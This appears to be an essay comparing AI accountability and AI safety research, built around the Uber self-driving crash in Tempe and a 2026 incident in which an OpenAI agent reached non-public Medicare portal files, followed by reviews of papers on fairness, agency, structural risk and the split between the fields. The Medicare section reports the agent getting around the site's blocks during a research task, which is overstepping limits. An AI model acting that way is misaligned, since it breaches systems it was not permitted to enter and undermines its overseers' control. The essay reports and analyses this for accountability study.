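At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a Volvo running Uber's experimental driving software hit and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. KPBS (2019), a public broadcaster, identified her as Elaine Herzberg. The car had an Uber employee behind the wheel, whose job was to take over if the software made a mistake.

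### The last six seconds

The car had been driving itself for about 19 minutes and was travelling at 44 mph. Its radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software never identified her as a pedestrian. The sequence below comes from the NTSB's final report on the crash, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

| Seconds before impact | Software's label for Herzberg | Predicted path |
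|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object, alternating | Standing still or along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

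The software predicted an object's path from its past positions and the typical goal for that type of object. A vehicle in a traffic lane, for example, would normally continue along the lane. The software assigned no goal to an unknown object, so it treated the object as stationary. Whenever it reclassified an object, it stopped using the object's past positions, so it lost the evidence that Herzberg was walking across the road.

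The software registered an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 m/s² or increasing the braking faster than 5 m/s³. The software then held off braking for one second, without warning the operator, while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. Uber told the NTSB it had added the delay because false alarms could make the car brake violently. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if that could still prevent the crash. Otherwise it would sound an alert and slow the car gently, as it did 0.2 seconds before hitting Herzberg at 39 mph.

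The delay is the most disturbing part of the design, but the earlier confusion about labels probably mattered more. If the software had started braking 1.2 seconds before impact, within its own limits, the braking would have reached only 6 m/s² by the time the car hit her, reducing its speed by about 8 mph to roughly 35 mph. At 2.6 seconds before impact, the car was just under 50 metres away and needed about 42 metres to stop within the same limits. It could have stopped in time if the software had predicted then that she would keep walking.

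The Volvo also had a factory system that could brake for pedestrians, but it switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movement across the road. The factory system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to under 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, and the real car was moving at the top of the speed range in which the system could respond to pedestrians. Both companies had considered the two systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritize competing commands. Their engineers solved both problems before Uber resumed testing that December.

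The operator's phone had been streaming a television show throughout the trip, and she looked down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. She looked down about six seconds before impact and looked up about one second before it. She told investigators she had been using the car's tablet, but its data showed no interaction near the time of the crash. In a police test under the same lighting, an officer in the car could see a colleague with a bicycle from 637 feet away. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or reduce the force of the impact.

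### The software's mistakes

The failure in Tempe was closer to a bad specification than to what "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" calls distributional shift, in which a system meets unfamiliar conditions. A pedestrian crossing outside a crosswalk was unfamiliar to the software but not to Uber. Its cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, its operators said they routinely met people crossing outside crosswalks, and it even used motorised dummies to train operators for jaywalkers. Its engineers had still designed software that did not assign pedestrians outside a crosswalk the goal of crossing the road.

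The braking delay was a trade-off between stopping needlessly and failing to brake for a real hazard. Suppose a needless emergency stop does 1 unit of harm, hitting a person does 1,000, and braking always prevents the collision. If *p* is the chance that the hazard is real, the car should brake whenever 1,000*p* is greater than 1 − *p*, or when *p* is above about 0.1%. If an operator catches 99 out of 100 real hazards, the expected harm from leaving the braking to her is only 10*p*, so the car should brake by itself only when *p* is above about 9%. If she misses half of the hazards, the threshold falls to about 0.2%.

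These numbers are invented, but they show why a designer who trusts the operator will accept software that brakes less readily, and how badly that design can fail if the trust is misplaced. Uber had cameras pointed at its operators and could have measured how attentive they were.

This way of describing the crash led to useful repairs. Uber's newer software kept an object's past positions when its label changed, accounted for jaywalking and no longer delayed braking. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the newer software started braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact. But a safety researcher could describe these repairs, and treat the operator only as a detection rate, as the calculation above does, without asking why there was only one operator in the car or who had allowed Uber to test it on that road.

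### The company's choices and the state's permission

Until autumn 2017, Uber put two people in each test car. One watched the road from the driver's seat, and the other recorded unusual events on a laptop. Uber then gave both jobs to one person, which let it run more cars, and said that a new tablet had made the recording easier. But the second person had also helped watch the road, and the tablet did not replace that help. Other companies, such as General Motors' subsidiary Cruise, used two safety drivers (Fortune, 2019).

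Uber banned phone use at the wheel but rarely checked the recordings from its cameras. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it identified 18 operators who had broken the rule. It dismissed nine and retrained the others. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed recordings of the Tempe operator before the crash. Uber's self-driving unit employed more than 1,000 people but had no safety division and no manager whose only job was to assess the risks of testing on public roads.

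Arizona did not require companies to submit a safety plan for approval before they tested self-driving cars. The federal road safety agency asked companies for safety self-assessments but did not require them. The NTSB recommended that the agency require these assessments and evaluate them, and that Arizona have experts review each application before granting a permit. Eight days after the crash, Arizona's governor suspended Uber's permission to test.

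The public had little say in Uber's tests. Passengers who took the free rides Uber offered during earlier tests had chosen to get in, but Uber stopped carrying passengers in November 2017. After that, the only outsiders exposed to the software were other road users, who had not been asked for their consent.

The assessments Reisman and colleagues proposed for public agencies would have suited this problem fairly well. Publishing a plan for comment before testing began might have led someone to ask how the car handled jaywalkers. Rights to an explanation and an appeal would not have helped Herzberg, because nobody had made a decision about her.

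An account that covers only the company and the state also leaves out a lot of engineering. A review board could have required two operators without discovering that the software erased an object's history when it changed the object's label. Even a careful company with a strict regulator would have to choose how certain its software should be before the car brakes.

Neither description naturally draws attention to the layout of the road. Near the crash site, the central reservation had a brick pattern that looked like a path, as well as signs telling pedestrians not to cross. The city later replaced the bricks with rocks.

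### Who was charged

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving software because she was distracted by her phone. The contributing factors it listed were Uber's inadequate safety culture, Arizona's weak oversight, and Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs. NTSB investigations do not assign blame or legal liability, and US law bars the use of the agency's reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages.

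Prosecutors charged the car's operator but not Uber. In March 2019, eight months before the NTSB adopted its final report, the county attorney for Yavapai County, Arizona, announced that there was no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. A grand jury in Maricopa County indicted the operator for negligent homicide in 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

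In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) describes cases where a person takes the blame for an automated system whose behaviour they could barely control. The term comes from a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a passage quoted by EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers, Elish says a moral crumple zone protects the technological system "at the expense of the nearest human operator". This can happen without anyone planning it. Elish posted a first version of the paper in 2016, two years before the Uber crash. An *Observer* column excerpted on the blog Memex later applied the idea to the Uber operator and compared her position with that of the operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant.

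Limited control is the part of the definition that fits Tempe least well. The operator could have taken over at any moment by braking or steering. Her training had covered jaywalkers, and Uber had forbidden her to use her phone. If a delivery driver had killed someone while watching television, few people would think it unfair to prosecute him.

Unlike a delivery driver, who has to steer, the operator had to sit for hours watching a machine that seldom required her to act. She had completed the route 73 times with the software driving. The NTSB called her long distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency", the tendency to stop paying attention to a system that usually works. Uber had also removed most of the safeguards that might have compensated for such a lapse, including the second operator and Volvo's automatic braking. The alert sounded 0.2 seconds before impact, too late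 for anyone to react.

Elish's idea therefore describes the punishment better than the cause. The operator was partly responsible, and the law reasonably held her to account. But prosecutors charged only her, not the people who had made an accident more likely by relying on one person's attention. Blaming her also did not fully protect Uber's system. Uber stopped all testing on public roads for nine months and closed its Tempe operation.

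### The Medicare portal

In a 2026 case, there was no equivalent of the Uber car's operator to blame. On 18 June (19 June in Australia), an AI agent reached non-public files on a government statistics website for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI, the US company behind ChatGPT, had assigned its agent to research public spending on medicine as part of an internal test. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, the site blocked some of the agent's requests, and the agent found a way around the blocks. It accessed information including aggregate health statistics and internal file names. OpenAI's review found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, and the Australian government described the impact as minor.

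Most of the anger concerned how long it took to tell anyone. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* gives the dates from documents released to parliament in November:

- *By 12 August*, OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident while reviewing old test and training runs.
- *On 10 September*, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address where members of the public can report security problems.
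- *On 11 September*, the agency's staff found the email, almost 36 hours after it arrived.
- *On 15 September*, they confirmed the weakness, informed Australia's signals intelligence agency and took the site offline.
- *On 17 September*, they briefed the responsible minister's advisers.
- *On 19 September*, the prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about it.

OpenAI was responsible for most of the delay, but the government took nine days to tell its own leaders. During that time, the agency's head of information security planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything about the incident without mutual agreement. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the incident public later in September.

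On 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney. The committee's chair called the incident "utterly unacceptable". Kwon said OpenAI had waited to understand the facts first, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. He also agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered the breach without the company's email.

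In KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, Kwon was asked why OpenAI had not gone straight to ministers. He said he thought staff saw it as "a technical situation" and wanted to contact their technical counterparts. This is a company's explanation of its own mistake, but the choice of inbox is consistent with it. It is also a rare direct sign that how people describe an incident can affect whom they think they should tell. Kwon said OpenAI would now notify affected organisations even before it fully understood what had happened. It had reported a more recent breach to the New South Wales government within 48 hours.

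In Australia, a government agency was the injured party and needed a company to disclose what its software had done, whereas in New York City, members of the public wanted agencies to disclose the software they used. OpenAI told the inquiry that it would welcome compulsory reporting.

On 10 November, the government accepted 18 recommendations from a review of the incident but did not publish the review. Albanese said the recommendations included mandatory reporting by AI companies, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) quotes weaker wording, under which the government would only "consider" mandatory reporting. The government also plans to introduce a law in 2027 and create a regulator that could fine companies for failing to report incidents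 quickly.

OpenAI had not faced charges by then. Australia's federal police said they had received no formal report of a crime and had not opened an investigation, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. The review suggested a new "failure to prevent" offence for a company that develops an AI model and does not take reasonable steps to stop it from causing harm. In Tempe, a similar offence would have made prosecutors examine the missing second operator, the unwatched recordings and the braking delay, as well as what the operator was doing with her phone. Uber had both built and run its test car, so prosecutors would have known which company to investigate. The offence as Information Age describes it applies to the developer, and it is less clear what would happen if another business had set the agent its task.

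## Did the choice of object cause the gaps?

The choice of object may have caused the gaps between the accountability documents and the safety documents, or the writers' professional backgrounds may have led to the same gaps whatever object they chose. The handling of the Medicare breach has the same two possible explanations. OpenAI's staff reported it to a security inbox, and Kwon thought they did so because they saw it as a technical matter. Perhaps describing the breach as technical led them to think only of technical contacts. Or perhaps they were security engineers, who would have written to other security engineers however they described it.

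The *vocabulary explanation* is that authors who name an object of study then look for the harms that object can cause and overlook others. Someone who studies an agent asks what it will do to achieve its objective, and may never ask whether a claimant can appeal. The *background explanation* is that authors' training, funders and existing worries come first, and they choose a noun to suit. A lawyer who already cares about appeals will write about decisions, because people appeal against decisions.

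If the vocabulary explanation is right, authors who study a new object with the same concerns should notice new harms, and people who hear different words for the same machine should judge it differently. If the background explanation is right, authors who study a new object should mainly find harms they already had reasons to care about, and authors with different concerns should find different harms in the same object. Both explanations could be partly true, since a term that one author chose for personal reasons may influence which harms later readers notice, even if they don't share those reasons.

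The 2015 priorities document was an agenda about agents and still included law and liability, which counts against a strong version of the vocabulary explanation. Authors who deliberately replaced one object of study with another provide a better test.

### From the algorithm to the courtroom

Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) argued in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* that researchers on fair machine learning had been studying the wrong thing. In their view, fairness is a property of a setting such as a court or a workplace, but researchers had treated it as a property of a model, with its inputs and outputs. They wanted researchers to study the *sociotechnical system*, meaning the technology together with the people and institutions that use it. They described five traps for researchers who leave the people out, and their main example was a score that judges use to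 assess the risk of releasing a defendant before trial.

- The *framing trap* is leaving out part of the system that has to be fair. Suppose a program recommends detaining 30 of every 100 defendants in each of two groups, and its designers guarantee equal treatment on that basis. The judge follows every recommendation for one group but releases 10 of the 30 in the other. The court now detains 30% of one group and 20% of the other, although the program works exactly as promised.
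- The *portability trap* is reusing a tool in a setting it does not suit. Programmers admire code that works anywhere, and the same kind of classifier can predict reoffending, loan default or poor performance at work. Ideas of fairness may differ even between two court districts.
- The *formalism trap* is treating fairness as something a formula can capture. Under a US guideline, a hiring test is suspect if one group passes at less than 80% of another group's rate. Some researchers used this figure as a definition of disparate impact, but in law it only starts the argument. Even if the test is related to the job, the applicant can point to an equally effective one that discriminates less.
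- The *ripple effect trap* is ignoring how a tool changes the people around it. Judges may defer to a score because it looks rigorous, or resist it because a private company produced it. A score for dangerousness may also lead them to think more about locking people up and less about rehabilitation, for which they have no score.
- The *solutionism trap* is never asking whether to build the tool at all. If defendants miss court dates because they are poor, for instance, paying their bus fares might achieve more than predicting which of them will be absent.

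Selbst and colleagues admit that studying everything connected to a program would remove the benefits of abstraction, which lets engineers ignore most of the world while they work on one part of it. They suggest that a study include at least one technical element and one social element, such as the score and the judge.

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, describe an objection to this kind of work that they call the scoping argument. Engineers complain that criticizing whole social systems produces advice too vague to build into a model. The complaint applies more to some traps than to others. A researcher can model a judge who overrides a third of the recommendations for one group, but changing the model will not show whether the court needs one.

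This change of object supports the vocabulary explanation better than any of the others. Two of the authors, Sorelle Friedler and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, had helped write a 2015 paper that turned the 80% guideline into a formula, and here they use that paper to illustrate the formalism trap. They were already concerned about discrimination in 2015, but they found fault with their earlier work when they studied the court instead of the algorithm.

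When the two computer scientists took up the sociotechnical system as their object of study, they also gained new co-authors, including the sociologist Janet Vertesi. The idea of a sociotechnical system came from science and technology studies, whose scholars had criticised AI research on similar grounds in the 1990s. In 2016, the Wisconsin Supreme Court had examined how judges use risk scores without any such theory, because supervising judges is part of its job. The new object clearly helped the two computer scientists see the judge's role, but people with other training had already considered it.

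### From one agent to many services

On the safety side, Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, expected advanced AI to take the form of a growing collection of *AI services*, and he objected to picturing it as a single agent. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), each service would do a limited task, such as translating a text or designing a circuit, and some would help engineers develop more services. Together they could be as capable as a superintelligent agent, without any one system having a reason to resist being switched off.

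This picture draws attention to the people who commission services, connect them and check the results. The main objection is that companies might still profit from making a superintelligent agent, even if Drexler was right that nobody needs one. Gwern Branwen had argued in a 2016 essay, *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, that systems limited to giving answers would be less useful than agents that act on their own, so companies would have good reason to build agents.

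Drexler's object of study was the service, a term that easily fits a credit score like SCHUFA's and much of the other software that accountability authors studied. He still used it to give a different answer to a question safety researchers were already asking, which was how to get the benefits of superintelligence without losing control of it. A researcher who cared about rejected borrowers could have used the same object to ask about them.

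### From accidents to incentives

Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, objected to the common practice of dividing AI risks into accidents and misuse. Both categories focus on the last step before the harm, either an engineer's mistake or a user's bad intentions. Zwetsloot and Dafoe also wanted to study *structure*, meaning the incentives and surroundings that make harmful choices more likely. They suggested that after an avalanche, it may be more useful to ask why the slope had become so steep than what set it off.

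Their historical example is the European railway system before the First World War. Interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise either quickly and completely or not at all, and some historians think this helped turn a crisis into a general war. The trains ran as intended and nobody misused them. AI could have a similar effect if better data analysis let one country find another's hidden nuclear missiles. The second country would then have a reason to strike early in a crisis, even if no AI system malfunctioned or took part in the fighting.

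Structural pressures can also cause what looks like an ordinary accident. Zwetsloot and Dafoe say Uber's engineers had turned off the emergency brake in the Tempe car because they feared an oversensitive system would look bad beside competitors' cars, and because they wanted to impress a new chief executive who was thinking of closing their unit. The NTSB's final report, published nine months later, complicates this account. Pressure to produce a smooth ride could explain the delay in braking, but not why the software kept losing track of Herzberg's path. Uber and Volvo also had technical reasons for switching off Volvo's brake.

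Zwetsloot and Dafoe's backgrounds fit what they noticed. Zwetsloot was a doctoral student in political science, and Dafoe had studied the causes of war. They mention "accidental algorithmic bias" only as a risk that single companies or countries can deal with. But Ali and colleagues soon found a case of bias that fits the structural perspective very well. Rival advertisers' bids made women more expensive to reach, so a cheap ad went mostly to men. Nobody had to intend that result, and no advertiser acting alone could have prevented it. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's object of study covered discrimination in markets, but they used it mainly to discuss conflict between states, as we would expect if researchers' backgrounds explained the gaps.

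Later writers disagreed about how the new vocabulary affects responsibility. Krueger (2023), in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, argued that calling a disaster an accident excuses developers who should have foreseen it, while calling it misuse suggests that they set out to cause it. He thought most developers were willing to accept some risk of catastrophe for a large personal benefit. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, replied that people do blame Boeing for the 737 MAX accidents, and that it was the word "structural" that suggested nobody in particular was at fault. Steven Byrnes added that the presidential commission on the Three Mile Island accident had assigned plenty of blame.

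These readers shared a forum and a concern about AI, but they drew opposite conclusions about blame from the word "accident". If the word leads some people to overlook negligence but not others, it cannot by itself explain why a whole literature overlooked negligence.

*Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, treats structure as a way of looking at any risk rather than as a separate class of risks. On this view, the Tempe crash can be an accident and also have structural causes. In a later comment, the post's author doubted that the abstraction was worth the confusion and preferred to ask how much malice, incompetence and incentives had each contributed.

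Another comment on the post borrows a scale from law. It runs from intended harm, through known side effects, known risks and risks the person should have known about, to harm nobody could have expected. This seems more useful for assigning responsibility than a choice between "accident" and "structure". In the Tempe case, for example, it would mean asking what Uber's managers knew about the risk when they removed the second operator.

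### Agency in the fairness field

Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, moved an object in the other direction. They presented their paper at the main conference on fairness, accountability and transparency, where researchers had mostly studied automated decisions, and asked them to study agency as well. They did not try to say which systems are agents. They listed four characteristics, each of which a system can have to a greater or lesser degree:

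- *Underspecification* is how far the system can achieve a goal without instructions about how to do it.
- *Directness of impact* is how far its actions affect the world without a person stepping in.
- *Goal-directedness* is how far it behaves as if someone had designed or trained it to achieve a measurable objective.
- *Long-term planning* is how far its decisions depend on one another over time, or its predictions look a long way ahead.

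One example is a literature review. With a search engine, a person has to type the queries, choose which papers to read and write the summary. A more agentic system would need only the subject and would search and select papers by itself, and the user might not be able to control which ones it chose. On this account, a factory robot can work for hours without a person and still have little agency, because it does only what its makers specified and affects only the product in front of it.

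With the list, nobody has to decide whether a thermostat qualifies. The list also separates systems that the phrase "automated decision" groups together. The program that produces a SCHUFA score has a measurable target, but it plans nothing, and a bank acts on the score. The agent that reached the Medicare files had a research task, chose its own way around the site's blocks, and needed several steps that depended on one another.

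Chan and colleagues accept that work on automated decisions had already described diffuse and long-term harms. They wanted to draw attention to systems that are given a task but not a method and operate for a long time in open-ended surroundings. Such systems could cause delayed harm, weaken collective decision-making, and concentrate power among very few people. They argue that anyone who rules out machine agency in principle will fail to notice when people give up their own agency.

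### Who is in control

Deborah Johnson and Mario Verdicchio warned in 2017 that talk of autonomous AI hides the people behind the systems. They called the belief that AI systems came to be as they are without human intervention "sociotechnical blindness". On their view, the behaviour of such systems is "in the control of the humans that design them". A company that says its system acted autonomously therefore draws attention away from its own choices.

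Chan and colleagues reply that developers do not fully control systems that learn and respond to their surroundings. They distinguish this from ordinary bugs, because such a system can produce results its makers did not foresee even when nothing in it is broken. They also argue that recognising a machine's agency does not move responsibility from people to the machine. They compare this to employment, where employees make their own choices but a court can hold an employer liable for hiring someone carelessly.

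The cases in Tempe and Australia suggest that each side is right about a different kind of control. Uber's engineers chose how their software treated unknown objects and how long it waited before braking, so Johnson and Verdicchio's description fits the crash. It fits the Medicare breach less well, because OpenAI had not told its agent to get around the site's blocks. But OpenAI decided to give the agent internet access and to run the test without closer supervision. Developers may not control a particular action but can still control whether to run the system, which is reason enough to hold them responsible.

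Readers may not separate agency from responsibility as carefully as Chan and colleagues do. They cite a mildly reassuring survey on fictional robots, in which people typically blamed the developers rather than the machine. The prosecution in Tempe suggests that shifting blame onto a nearby person may be a more realistic danger than shifting it onto software.

David Krueger co-wrote both the 2018 paper on reward modelling with Leike and this 2023 paper, which allows an unusually direct comparison. In 2018, he and his co-authors considered one agent and one user, and set aside the question of whose preferences should count. In 2023, he and a different group wrote about harm to marginalised people and to others whom designers had not considered. Both papers were about agents, so the change in the harms they covered is hard to explain by vocabulary. Other influences may have contributed, since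 five years had passed and his co-authors and audience had changed.

The researchers' backgrounds are a better guide to which harms they discussed than the terms they used for what they studied. The choice of object had more effect on where they looked for causes and remedies. Friedler and Venkatasubramanian were concerned about discrimination both before and after 2019, but only studying the court would lead them to model the judge. Zwetsloot and Dafoe could not have recommended changing incentives if they had looked only at the engineer's last mistake.

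### Experiments with different words

*Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!* (Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues, 2022) directly tested the basic mechanism behind the vocabulary explanation in two online experiments, in which people read about the same kind of system under different names.

In the first, each of 397 participants saw one of ten terms for a system, including "algorithm", "computer program", "robot" and "artificial intelligence", and learned nothing else about it. The system seemed less controllable when it was called "artificial intelligence" than when it was called a "computer program", and more like a human being than it did under most of the other terms. The term accounted for 44% of the variation in how familiar the system seemed, but only 14% of the variation in how controllable it seemed and 11% of the variation in how complex it seemed.

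The same participants then compared the system with a human on 13 tasks, such as predicting reoffending and diagnosing illness. The term used for the system made no significant difference to these comparisons. Langer and colleagues suggest that comparing it with a human led people to think of every system simply as "not a human".

In the second experiment, 622 participants read a short story about a worker called Chris. In one version, a system assigns him a machine part to check. In the other, it rates his work from recordings of his phone calls. Langer and colleagues gave the system one of six names, or replaced it with a human manager. Participants rated the system as fairer when it was called an "algorithm" or a "sophisticated statistical model" than when it was called "artificial intelligence". They also trusted it more under those two names and "robot". The names made no significant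 difference on a seven-question scale of procedural justice, which asked, for example, whether the procedure was free of bias.

The effect of a name also depended on the task. "Sophisticated statistical model" received the most favourable ratings for fairness and trust when the system judged Chris's calls, and the least favourable when it assigned him maintenance work. A legislator therefore could not make every system sound fairer with that term.

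These experiments show that words can affect judgements of a system when people know little else about it. They are weaker evidence about the accountability and safety documents. The participants were members of the public, mostly in Britain, while Barocas and Amodei had studied their subjects for years. Langer and colleagues measured trust and impressions, but did not ask anyone to list possible harms or say who should answer for them. Their results may apply better to legislators, who often vote on software they have never seen.

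In *Defining AI in Policy versus Practice* (2020), Krafft, Young and colleagues surveyed AI researchers and reviewed policy documents to compare how experts and officials define AI. The researchers preferred definitions based on what a system does technically, while definitions in the policy documents tended to compare systems with human thinking or behaviour. Krafft and colleagues warned that the comparison with humans suits hypothetical future machines better than software already in use, so officials who rely on it may neglect present problems.

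That warning assumes that the definition shapes the policy. Canada's Directive is a partial counterexample. It defines a system by whether it assists or replaces human judgement, which loosely compares the system with people, yet it still covers a simple spreadsheet. The Treasury Board wanted to regulate administrative decisions and wrote a definition that covered them. A survey that finds two groups using different definitions cannot show whether the definitions or the groups' purposes came first.

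### Who writes with whom

Several recent studies measure how separate the two literatures have become. Roytburg and Miller collected 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, sorted them using lists of 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, and looked at who had written with whom. They found that 83.1% of collaborations were between authors on the same side. If the two sides are about equal in size, random pairing would give about 50%, so the separation is substantial.

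The links between the sides also depend on few people. When Roytburg and Miller removed the 400 best-connected authors from the network, the share of collaborations within one side rose to 90.7%. But they classified 51% of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers as mixed, because the work of those authors matched keywords from both lists. Many researchers evidently write about subjects from both fields even if they seldom have co-authors from the other side.

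Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, compared 1,775 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences with 1,780 safety papers. They used a language model to score the full text of each paper for how directly it engaged with the other field and how far it combined the two. They classified 95.4% of the papers as "disengagement". Only 59 papers did what they call critical bridging, which means working on a shared problem while being open about disagreements.

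The 95.4% figure sounds worse than it is. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to discuss the tensions between the fields, but they gave the lowest engagement score to any paper that never mentioned the other field. A study of errors in face recognition may have no reason to discuss superintelligence. They also found that the fields shared concerns, including transparency, reproducible research and weak governance. The clearest difference was in timing. Ethics papers dealt more with injustice and harm that had already happened, and safety papers dealt more with risks that new capabilities might bring.

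Neither study can show what caused the split, because neither can compare the two fields as they were forming. Roytburg and Miller's data start in 2020, and the ethics papers in Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's sample start in 2018. By 2020 the fields had their own meetings and reading lists. A student who joined one of them that year would have picked up its vocabulary, colleagues and worries at about the same time, so we cannot tell from later papers which of these came first in 2014.

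Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, argue for a version of the background explanation. They used a language model to classify 69,290 conference papers and found that 78% of ethics papers and 11% of safety papers mentioned harms that affect society directly. Only 8 of the 2,182 safety papers mentioned race. They attribute this neglect to the intellectual roots of AI safety, which earlier critics had traced to movements including effective altruism and, further back, eugenics.

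The gap between 78% and 11% comes partly from the definitions. Silva and Oduro told the model to classify a paper as ethics if it was about harms to people and groups, and as safety if it was about making highly capable systems secure or aligned, so papers that mention harm to society were more likely to count as ethics. The finding about race is harder to explain this way, but race is rare throughout the sample. Silva and Oduro identified only 254 papers focused on it, and more than half came from three ethics conferences. Most machine-learning researchers ignore the subject, including many with no connection to the movements that Silva and Oduro criticise.

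Training has a more direct effect in the survey by Bo and colleagues, who questioned 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17. Those with technical backgrounds tended to place less value on research with human subjects, such as interviews and field studies, and to collaborate less with other disciplines. A researcher who distrusts interviews is less likely to learn what a benefits claimant went through, whether the paper is about decision systems or agents. The survey took place about a decade after the first agendas, and many participants came from a single conference, so it shows only that training can have this effect.

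There is even less evidence about funders. Silva and Oduro mention that safety researchers have overlapping funding networks, but none of these studies tested whether a grant changed what an author studied or what the author called it.

Silva and Oduro quote a 2023 interview that gives at least some direct evidence about priorities. Asked about present dangers such as biometric surveillance, Max Tegmark said that once people are extinct, "all these other issues cease to even matter". Tegmark had co-written the 2015 priorities document, which discusses privacy and inequality. He knew about these harms while he was writing about agents, and he thought extinction was more important.
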